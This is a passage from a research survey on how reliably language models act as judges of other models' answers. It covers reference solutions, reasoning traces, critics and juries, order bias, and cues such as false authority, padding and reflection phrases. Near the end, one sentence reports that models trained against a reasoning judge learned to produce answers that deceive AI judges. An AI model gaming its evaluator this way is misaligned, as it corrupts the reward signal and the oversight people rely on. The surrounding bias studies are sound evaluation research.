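Other graders avoid much of the difficulty because they are given a correct solution. The automatic grader in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) is Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines, but the paper still relies on human experts for all its main results. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better grading when a multi-step procedure uses reference solutions. A judge with a reference doesn't have to solve the problem, so these results don't establish that it could check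 a stronger model's proof without a reference, and a new research problem may not have one.

Harder proofs are also harder for people to label. Graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs written by language models, marked fewer than 3% of their judgments as uncertain, but after the first few hundred proofs they also saw a summary by OpenAI's o4-mini. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often graders agreed with o4-mini before and after this change. If graders rely on such help for proofs they can't fully follow, a test that uses their labels may partly measure whether the judge agrees with the model that helped them.

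### Is checking easier than solving?

A weaker judge can compare a stronger model's answers if checking an answer is easier than producing it. A completed Sudoku grid takes far less work to check than to fill in, because the judge only has to look for repeated digits. Checking a factual answer, however, takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Lu and colleagues found that judging brought larger gains on Sudoku, logic problems and competition mathematics than on factual questions.

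Pandit and colleagues offer a more general argument for checking. The three generators in Hard2Verify judged their own solutions, and on most problems they judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that accepts all its own steps gets the same score for judging as for writing. If 60% of its steps are correct, it judges 60% correctly without finding any errors, and catching a few errors is then enough to raise its judging score above its writing score. Claude Sonnet 4's results are better evidence. It rarely wrote a complete proof, but its balanced accuracy in judging whole solutions was 78.2%, although its own poor solutions made up part of that test.

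The opposite position is that a judge fails where it cannot solve the problem. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, when judges wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, they had made a mistake in their own solution 39% of the time. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested a related idea with pairs of revised answers, one of which drew on user feedback. The judge preferred that answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could have made the improvement itself, and 72.2% of the time where it could not, which is still well above chance. However, the pairs tested more than correctness, and a smaller model wrote them.

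In mathematics, a weaker reasoning judge can still be useful if the error is in a step it can check. This is less likely with stronger generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot. On factual questions, the judge can check little without the relevant knowledge, and even the stronger judges in Zhou and colleagues' study failed on hard text-reasoning problems. Code falls somewhere in between: Qwen3-8B was right on 81% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs but only 60% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Running the programs on good tests would be more reliable than using the judge in both cases.

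A weaker judge may also fail because a new model works differently from those the judge has been tested on. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used judges to compare records of how models had reached correct answers, then used the comparisons to predict how well newer models would do on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline that ignored the records. But in a test of the method on early 2025, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models.

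## Does the judge do better when it sees the other model's reasoning?

When the generator is a reasoning model, a developer can show the judge only the final answer or both the answer and the trace, the long chain of thought that led to that answer.

A trace can help because it gives the judge something to check. If a model answers 398 to 17 × 24, a judge that sees only the answer has to redo the multiplication, but a judge that sees the trace can find the error in a line such as "17 × 20 = 330". On a question of fact, there may be nothing comparable to check. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B has to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". In its trace, the model puts the song on the wrong album, recalls a fan with a connection to the band, and settles on the wrong name. A judge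 that doesn't know the answer may take these details as evidence for the name, although they come from the same faulty memory.

### Verdicts with and without the chain

Tu and colleagues had judges grade answers one at a time, once seeing only the answer and once also seeing the generator's reasoning. They took 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (facts that have to be combined), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH500 (competition problems). Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated the answers. The ten judges came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 series, plus GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Without thinking first, each judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection can simply mean doubt.

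The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, of which 116 were correct and 384 wrong. Each cell gives two figures, first for the judge seeing only the answer, then for the judge also seeing the reasoning chain. The table's error figures are converted from the paper's, which are shares of all 500 answers. Balanced accuracy again estimates how often the judge would pick the correct answer from a pair.

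| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% / 96% | 50% / 86% | 67% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% / 94% | 58% / 74% | 68% / 60% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 75% / 85% | 19% / 57% | 78% / 64% |
| GPT-4o | 89% / 83% | 30% / 29% | 79% / 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% / 75% | 45% / 23% | 73% / 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% / 56% | 29% / 8% | 81% / 74% |

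When the judges saw the other model's reasoning chain, balanced accuracy fell for nine of the ten, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose by less than three points. The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers. The three strong judges became more selective, and Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the chain to find errors. Claude's agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three quarters of the answers are wrong, so a judge can raise its agreement by rejecting more answers, right or wrong. Claude accepted 105 of the 116 correct answers without the chain and only 65 with it.

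The strong judges' selectivity also depended on which model wrote the chain. When GPT-4o saw the chain, it accepted slightly fewer of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, but more of Qwen3-14B's (37%, up from 29%), Qwen3-32B's (38%, up from 32%) and DeepSeek-V3.1's (87%, up from 17%). Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the chain and 63% with it. The other four judges tested on DeepSeek's chains accepted more than 90% with the chain.

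Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning chains look plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. Part of the jump may come from something odd about DeepSeek's answers when they are shown without the chain. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest judge, rejected 66% of those wrong answers but only 23% of Qwen3-8B's. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Even so, a judge that accepts 87% of wrong answers is of little use, however it performed without the chain.

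When Qwen3-8B judged its own GSM8K answers, it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong ones with the reasoning chain, compared with 12 without it. Its agreement with the labels still rose from 75.2% to 94.6% with the chain, but 94% of the answers are correct, so accepting all of them would have done about as well.

A balanced set of 70 correct and 70 wrong answers from MATH500 avoids this problem. On this set, seeing the chain lowered accuracy for five of six judges. Qwen3-14B fell furthest, from 80.0% to 56.4%, because it accepted 61 of the 70 wrong answers with the chain and only 24 without it. GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, while Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got only two or three more answers wrong. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 52.9% to 63.6%. Mathematical chains contain steps that a judge could check, but these judges had to reply at once, without room to check them.

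### Fluency and false statements

To find out what in the chain influences the verdict, Tu and colleagues added four irrelevant facts that are common knowledge, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, to Qwen3-8B's chains. These interrupted the argument without making it false. In other versions, they replaced some or all of the facts with false statements, such as that the orbit takes 100 days. The table gives the share of all answers that each judge accepted when the added statements came at the start of the chain. About 45% of these answers were correct.

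| Judge | Original chain | True statements added | False statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The interruption alone had a large effect on most judges. False statements often lowered acceptance further, but acceptance did not fall steadily as their number grew. The position of the statements also affected acceptance. With true statements at the end instead of the start, Qwen3-8B accepted 86.0% and GPT-4o 39.2%.

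Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that judges rely on both fluency and factual accuracy. It is also evidence of poor judgment, because the added statements have no bearing on whether the answer is correct. Rejecting a chain because of a remark about the Earth is no more reliable than accepting one because it reads well. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the correct ones, and GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59%.

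Judges that think before the verdict might do better. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made verdicts more consistent under several kinds of bias (about 91%, against 85% without thinking), but they did not test other models' traces. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested a reasoning judge, o4-mini, on chains with altered steps. When o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to write that the step followed directly from the previous one. It caught alterations more often in steps with fractions, roots or sums than in steps with procedural words such as "let" or "substitute". So a reasoning judge, too, can accept a step because it sounds right, especially when there is no concrete expression to check.

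### An independent critic

A trace is one-sided because only the model that produced the answer explains it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared a generator's defence of its answer with an independent critique, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. It tested five pairings of a stronger generator and a weaker judge. Unlike a trace, a defence is written for the judge, but it is also one-sided.

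The defence made judges more likely to agree with the generator whether it was right or wrong. In three of the five pairings, when a critic was added, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often than with the defence alone, and rejected about as many correct answers as before. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so it didn't have to invent an objection. Almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

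In the other two pairings, the critic did not help. It was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critique instead of checking it. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had checked the answer itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

### A jury that lists faulty steps

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) leave reading the trace entirely to several critics. The researchers work at Amazon AGI and evaluate their own system.

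The software divides a trace into numbered steps, and each juror independently lists the defects it finds. For each defect, the juror must name the steps, quote the faulty claim, explain the mistake and rate its severity. A fatal defect involves a false general rule or fact, such as a wrong formula. A major defect is serious but local, such as an arithmetic slip, and a minor one is a small imprecision that doesn't affect the outcome. A fourth label, neutral, covers choices that are merely different. The prompt includes an instruction to drop any criticism that could apply equally well to another problem.

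The system then merges the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, one model reads the trace again with all the findings attached and decides which to keep. In deliberation, the jurors argue under a moderator that sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace. The moderator chooses which juror speaks next and stops when no new arguments appear. The final list contains defects that a majority of jurors supported or that none disputed.

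Most of the tests use the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify. The score is again the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, and a step counts as flagged if it has any defect rated minor or worse. Among single judges, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5). Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed 37.5% of the wrong steps.

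| Jury | Best member alone | All findings pooled | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four proprietary models and GLM-5.2 | 83.9 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open models | 65.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, sampled three times | 69.3 | 80.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, sampled three times | 60.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 |

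Juries of open models gained 11 to 15 points over their best member, mainly by catching more wrong steps. Most of that gain comes from pooling the jurors' findings. Deliberation produces a single list without duplicates, but it adds at most about two points and sometimes lowers the score by one, and the 95% intervals extend about three points either way. A majority vote did much worse, scoring between 54.5 and 75.0, because jurors seldom flag exactly the same step. Three readings by gpt-oss-120b did as well as five different models, so a jury doesn't need different models.

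The three-sample gpt-oss jury cost $12.35 to judge 200 solutions with deliberation and $6.50 with consolidation, while one pass by Opus 4.6 cost $79.13. The stated cost of 8 to 16% of a frontier judge comes from these figures. The jury cost less because its price per token was lower, and with deliberation it used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus. Opus's size isn't public, so we can't use the formula for inference compute to check whether the jury also used fewer operations. Wang and colleagues give no cost for GPT-5.4, which on its own scored slightly higher than this jury.

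Hard2Verify contains finished solutions of about 2,000 tokens, not raw reasoning traces. DeltaBench is closer to raw traces, with 1,236 long chains of thought from models such as DeepSeek-R1. On DeltaBench, the gpt-oss jury scored 61.5, Opus 58.4 and GPT-5.4 61.8. Of the sections the jury flagged, human annotators had labelled only 17% as faulty or useless, so most of its flags were false alarms by that standard.

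A flaw in a trace also doesn't always make the answer wrong, because the model may correct it later. Wang and colleagues ran a jury of four open models on 1,920 traces for problems from AIME 2026. The jury found at least one defect, not counting neutral ones, in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with correct answers. Rejecting every answer whose trace had such a defect would catch 97% of the wrong answers and reject 33% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 82%. Wang and colleagues did not have the same jury judge the answers alone, so it is unclear how much the traces contributed.

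### Trace, answer, or answer first?

A judge has to see the reasoning when it is judging the reasoning itself, as with a proof. Wrongly accepting a proof can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a wrongly accepted proof ends the search for a better one, whereas a wrongly rejected proof stays available. The search therefore accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts favour it. Requiring only 14 would raise the rate of wrong acceptances from about 1% to 17%.

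The evidence favours withholding the reasoning trace when only the final answer matters and the judge replies at once. This applies most to weak judges, questions of fact, and traces from strong generators. A trace is more likely to help a judge that can check the steps before replying and must point to a specific error, preferably with several independent readings. For arithmetic, software can sometimes test the trace instead. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that treats the trace as a program, recalculates the answer with one quantity changed, and compares the result with the model's own answer to the changed question.

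None of these studies showed a judge the answer first and the trace afterwards, but the results from Tu and colleagues give a rough idea of what might happen if the trace could only turn an acceptance into a rejection. On DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, GPT-4o would accept at most 17% of the wrong ones and at least 91% of the correct ones, giving a balanced accuracy between 87% and 95%. It scored 88% with the answer alone and 55% with the trace. But on Qwen3-8B's answers, Claude would reach at most 78%, below its 81% with the answer alone, because it rejects so many correct answers after reading the trace. A judge that reads the trace second should therefore change its verdict only if it finds an error that affects the answer.

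A judge that has to grade the reasoning itself should probably do so before it learns whether the result was correct. In tests on AI agents, *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) found that knowing the outcome of a run inflated the judge's score for the process.

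## Which errors remain after the judge has thought?

At high effort, o3-mini judged 283 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs correctly. Of its 67 failures, 50 were in knowledge, 10 in reasoning, 7 in mathematics and none in coding. Longer thinking therefore removes some kinds of error much better than others.

### Facts the judge doesn't know

The table gives consistent accuracy by subject. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini with the Arena-Hard prompt. Xu and colleagues tested o1 with their version of that prompt, which does not allow ties.

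| Judge | Knowledge (154 pairs) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.65% | 54.08% | 75.00% | 59.52% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.99% | 69.39% | 83.93% | 83.33% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.53% | 89.80% | 87.50% | 100% |
| o1 | 78.57% | 82.65% | 92.86% | 92.86% |

Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high removed a net 20 of its 30 reasoning failures, but only 7 of its 57 knowledge failures. Changing the model did more for knowledge. With the same prompt and medium effort, o1 judged 26 more pairs correctly than o3-mini, and 19 of those were knowledge pairs. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, but o1 is probably larger and so probably stores more facts.

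Everything a judge writes comes from its weights, the text in front of it and random sampling. If all it has learned and read makes two versions of a fact equally likely, the probabilities of what it writes are the same whichever version is true. It will therefore pick the right one half of the time, however long it thinks. On the jaw muscle question, a judge can work out which way the jaw moves if it knows where the lateral pterygoid attaches, but not otherwise. Thinking can still help a judge recall something it learned but doesn't retrieve at once, or rule out an answer that contradicts other facts. This may explain some of the seven pairs that o3-mini gained.

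Missing facts probably didn't cause all 50 knowledge failures. The category includes physics, where many questions need a calculation, and some labels may be wrong. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 make far fewer errors.

Outside information, such as a reference answer or search results, could help when the judge lacks a fact. With search, the judge would still have to decide which source to trust.

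### Reasoning in ordinary language

ReasoningJudgeBench has a similar gap between subjects, and it is widest for questions that Xu and colleagues call everyday reasoning.

| Judge | Mathematics (260 pairs) | Several steps of inference (598) | Specialist subjects (300) | Everyday reasoning (325) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 90.38% | 77.59% | 65.33% | 58.15% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 91.92% | 65.72% | 57.33% | 49.85% |
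| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15% | 65.05% | 41.67% | 40.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.54% | 68.39% | 46.67% | 42.15% |
| GPT-4o | 54.23% | 51.34% | 39.33% | 32.31% |

R1 leads GPT-4o by 32 points in mathematics but by less than 8 in everyday reasoning, where GPT-4.1, a chat model, scores slightly higher than R1. Guessing at random for each order of the two responses would score 25%.

The "everyday" questions are harder than they sound. Of the 325 pairs, 271 come from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of tasks designed to be harder than an earlier set. These pairs cover the order of adjectives (114), causes (89) and ambiguous references (68). The other 54 come from StrategyQA, whose questions don't state the steps needed to answer them. For example, to say whether Aristotle used a laptop, a judge has to compare when he lived with when laptops were invented.

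The gap probably exists partly because a judge often can't calculate the answer to an everyday question and compare the responses with it, as it can in mathematics. In "The manager told the visitor that she was late", "she" could be either person, and a judge that thinks at length can build a good case for both. Some labels may also be open to dispute. R1's training on automatically checkable problems also favours mathematics and code.

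Training on verbal logic helped J4R mainly on questions similar to its training data. It got 53 more pairs right than the judge it started from in the multi-step inference split, where nearly half of the questions come from ReClor, one of its two training sources. In everyday reasoning, it got 14 more pairs right, which raised its score to 36.92%.

### Verdicts that depend on the order

A judge can fail a pair by flipping its verdict or by choosing the wrong answer both times. The table separates these failures on ReasoningJudgeBench, assuming that every verdict was readable.

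| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.25% | 26.50% | 28.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.53% | 27.11% | 14.36% |
| o3-mini (medium) | 65.14% | 16.59% | 18.27% |
| o1 | 73.10% | 12.47% | 14.43% |

R1 and o1 choose the wrong answer in both orders about equally often, so the whole difference between their scores comes from flips, where the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. R1 is wrong in both orders half as often as GPT-4o, but it flips about as often.

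Judges flip more often on harder pairs. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on four benchmarks and found them least consistent on JudgeBench. When a judge detects little difference between two answers, their order can determine its verdict. J1 70B still flipped on 20.6% of JudgeBench pairs after its training, which is about half of its failures under the consistent accuracy rule.

Reasoning judges tend to favour the answer they read last. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on four sets of human preference pairs. On one of them, Emerton-DPO, R1 picked the answer people preferred 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same family, picked it 39% of the time when it came first and 93% when it came second. Averaged over the four sets, the gap between the two positions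 was 11 points for R1 and 34.5 for V3, so in this family thinking reduced the preference for later answers but didn't remove it.

Training can make a judge less likely to flip its verdict when the two answers swap places, but some of the flips it removes become firm errors, where the judge is wrong in both orders. After J4R's training, the judge flipped on 43 fewer JudgeBench pairs. It judged 27 more pairs correctly in both orders and 16 more wrongly in both, which raised firm errors from 69 to 85. J1's consistency reward had a similar effect on PPE's correctness pairs, where Whitehouse and colleagues' figures imply that firm errors rose from 24.1% to 27.4% as flips fell. Running a judge in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts doesn't catch these errors.

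A judge that scores each answer separately produces ties instead of flips. J1's single-answer version tied on 16.6% of JudgeBench pairs at 70B, compared with 8.0% at 8B. But the 70B model scored the wrong answer higher on only 23.4% of pairs, compared with 34.3% for the 8B model. Perhaps the larger model gives equal scores where the smaller one picks a winner by chance.

Whitehouse and colleagues reduced ties by sampling several scores for each answer and averaging them. If one answer gets 8, 8 and 7 and the other gets 8, 7 and 7, averaging breaks the tie between their first scores. This takes more compute, and a very small difference between averages may still be noise.

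### Output without a usable verdict

Some judges reason at length but never give a verdict that the scoring program can read. The 7B RM-R1 and JudgeLRM-7B had such format problems in tests by Xu and colleagues. RM-R1 got credit for only 2 of the 42 coding pairs in JudgeBench and 11 of the 300 pairs on specialist subjects in ReasoningJudgeBench.

Consistent accuracy magnifies the effect of unreadable outputs because both outputs for a pair have to be readable. If a share f of outputs is unreadable and failures are independent, only (1 − f)² of pairs can be scored as correct. That is 90% of pairs when f is 5%, and 81% when it is 10%. If four outputs in ten were unreadable, a judge that would otherwise score 45% would drop to about 16%, close to the 7B RM-R1's overall score on JudgeBench.

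In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the thinking and scores of gpt-oss-120b. After this stage, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. Reinforcement learning then lowered the rate to under 1%, and most of the improvement from that stage came from better formatting. When a study reports that reinforcement learning made a judge more accurate, some of the gain may likewise come from the judge producing more verdicts that a program can read.

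Missing or unreadable verdicts are the easiest errors to deal with. Software can detect a missing verdict and sample another, and developers can give the judge more tokens to finish. Researchers can report the share of unreadable outputs separately so that readers don't mistake a formatting fault for poor judgment.

### Length, popularity and authority

Judges also respond to cues that have nothing to do with correctness. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) illustrates a preference for length with the question "What is the capital of France?" A biased judge rejects the single word "Paris" in favor of a full sentence that names Madrid and mentions its art and culture. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting influence both human and AI judges. JudgeBench controls for many such cues, so its scores are weak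 evidence of how a judge would handle answers that differ in style.

Jayarao and colleagues added cues to RewardBench pairs and counted how often Qwen3 4B kept its verdict. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the benchmark's categories. The last row covers only Chat Hard and Reasoning.

| Added cue | Changed without thinking | Changed with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark about one assistant | 10.8% | 6.2% |
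| A claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 13.5% | 8.2% |
| A label naming the author (Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert) | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| A statement about the author's gender, race or health | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Padding in the worse answer | 26.1% | 16.5% |

Thinking reduced the number of changed verdicts in every row. But the judge sampled its outputs at random, so some verdicts would have changed without any cue. The irrelevant remark gives a rough idea of this background rate. With thinking, the author labels changed hardly more verdicts than the remark did, so there is little sign that the name "Qwen3" influenced this Qwen3 judge. The test doesn't show which author the changed verdicts favoured, and it can't detect a preference based on the text itself. Judges' tendency to accept errors from their own model family is a better-supported reason for concern.

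Padding had a clear effect only in Chat Hard, where it changed 28.1% of verdicts even with thinking, compared with 10.9% for the irrelevant remark. In Reasoning, padding changed 4.9% of verdicts and the remark changed 3.4%. A judge has less reason to go by length when it can work out which answer is correct.

Wang, Lou and colleagues used stronger cues on larger models. They added a false claim of majority support, or a made-up appeal to authority, to wrong answers. They tested preference pairs and ten-option factual questions from MMLU-Pro. The factual part therefore measures how models answer under pressure more than how they compare two answers. The table shows accuracy changes averaged over four preference sets and four factual subjects.

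| Judge | Type | False majority, preference pairs | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | chat model | −7.3 points | −6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat model | −32.5 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | −20.5 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | chat model | −36.5 | −13.8 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | reasoning model | −27.8 | −19.8 |

In both families, the reasoning model lost less accuracy to majority claims than the chat model did, although the paper states that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to them. GPT-4o, also a chat model, lost the least. In the false authority test, R1 lost about half as much accuracy as V3, while the distilled Llama lost more than the ordinary Llama. Small differences mean little here, because R1's accuracy on unaltered chemistry questions varied from 76% in the majority test to 91% in the authority test.

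R1 lost only 3 points to false authority in mathematics, but 12 in psychology, 13 in chemistry and 17 in history. This fits the earlier point about missing facts, since R1 can redo a calculation but can't look up a citation. In one chemistry example, R1 reached the correct answer, then gave it up because of the cited claim. A judge with access to search could make the same mistake with an unreliable web page.

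Reasoning models may also have their own bias. Wang, Lou and colleagues found that R1-type judges were more likely to choose the later answer when phrases that imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think about it", appeared between the options. They call this superficial reflection bias. Reasoning traces are full of such phrases, so this bias could be another reason to be careful about showing a judge the generator's trace.

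Wang, Lou and colleagues also tested three remedies, for which they report the largest improvements:

| Remedy | Preference pairs | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that warn the judge about biases | up to 19% | up to 14% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | up to 27% | inconsistent |
| Asking the judge to reconsider its reasoning | up to 10% | up to 16% |

Reconsidering especially helped reasoning models, while the examples helped chat models more on preference pairs. These are best cases, so average gains are likely to be smaller.

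These weaknesses matter more when a judge provides the reward in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that models trained against a reasoning judge learned to produce answers that deceived AI judges.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Accuracy scores don't show when a judge picks the right answer but explains the choice badly. Two groups at Alibaba used HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with human preferences and written reasons, to measure how often this happens.

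*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for the R1-distilled 7B RM-R1. The researchers also checked solutions to mathematics problems, where correct answers with invalid working were very rare.

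In one example, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge says that both answers are factually correct and chooses the first for its structure. The human reviewer also chooses the first, but because the second contains historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge misses these errors, which should have decided the comparison.

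A critique counts as flawed if it doesn't match the main points of the human critique, so some flawed critiques may be true but about something else. A language model decides whether the points match. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro made this decision correctly 92% of the time. When the models judged critiques without seeing the human one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5-mini 49%.

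Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the human's reasons a judge finds. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points, and each judge listed its five main reasons. Another model then matched the two lists, using each reason at most once. The score for a pair is

rationale consistency = total strength of the matches / number of human reasons,

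where a full match counts as 1. Even the best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

One test item asks for adverts for a game called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second answer, noting that the first leaves out the name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, and that the second leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Both o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer, but o3 found three of the expert's four points and o3-mini found none. Instead, o3-mini praised the emoji and a heading that advertised fewer than 100 characters, without checking the length.

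A score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of a judge's reasons are false. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, so a judge's five reasons can't always cover them all, and two careful people would list different ones. The human reasons are also mostly matters of preference. On a hard pair, a judge that has solved the problem and found the answer that matches its solution has a sound reason for its verdict, even if it describes the other answer's mistake vaguely.

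A judge that sees a correct conclusion and overlooks faulty reasoning shows what *BiasScope* (2026) calls fallacy-oversight bias. On a benchmark that labels answers by their final result, this bias doesn't lower the judge's score and may even raise it, but it can do more harm on proofs.

Both groups used human reasons to improve training. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique matched the human's main points. A wrong verdict earned 0 and unreadable output earned −1. For both models they compared, this worked better than rewarding the verdict alone. Human critiques are expensive, so they trained a second model to predict the reward for pairs without one, and kept updating it as the judge changed.

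Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons match a human's, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons gets no reward. The score, called average precision, is higher when the matching reasons come early in the judge's list. Suppose the human gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match. Precision is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, because two of the first three match, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the first and second reasons matched instead, the reward would be 0.5.

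Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency, whereas the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. The combined reward also improved the verdicts. The judge reached 82.0% on JudgeBench, 7 points more than with the verdict reward alone, and 87.1% on RM-Bench, a gain of 3 points. Learning to give better reasons on preference pairs therefore seems to help on hard correctness pairs too.

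*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DECERT, a method that is meant to work without human reasons. It assesses whether a justification is valid and whether it supports the verdict. When several samples reach the same correct verdict, DECERT trains the judge to prefer the better-justified one. This raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by up to 14.8 points, so checking the reasons may also reduce dependence on order. But justifications are hard to assess reliably, since Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged about a quarter of the critiques in the small test without human reasons.
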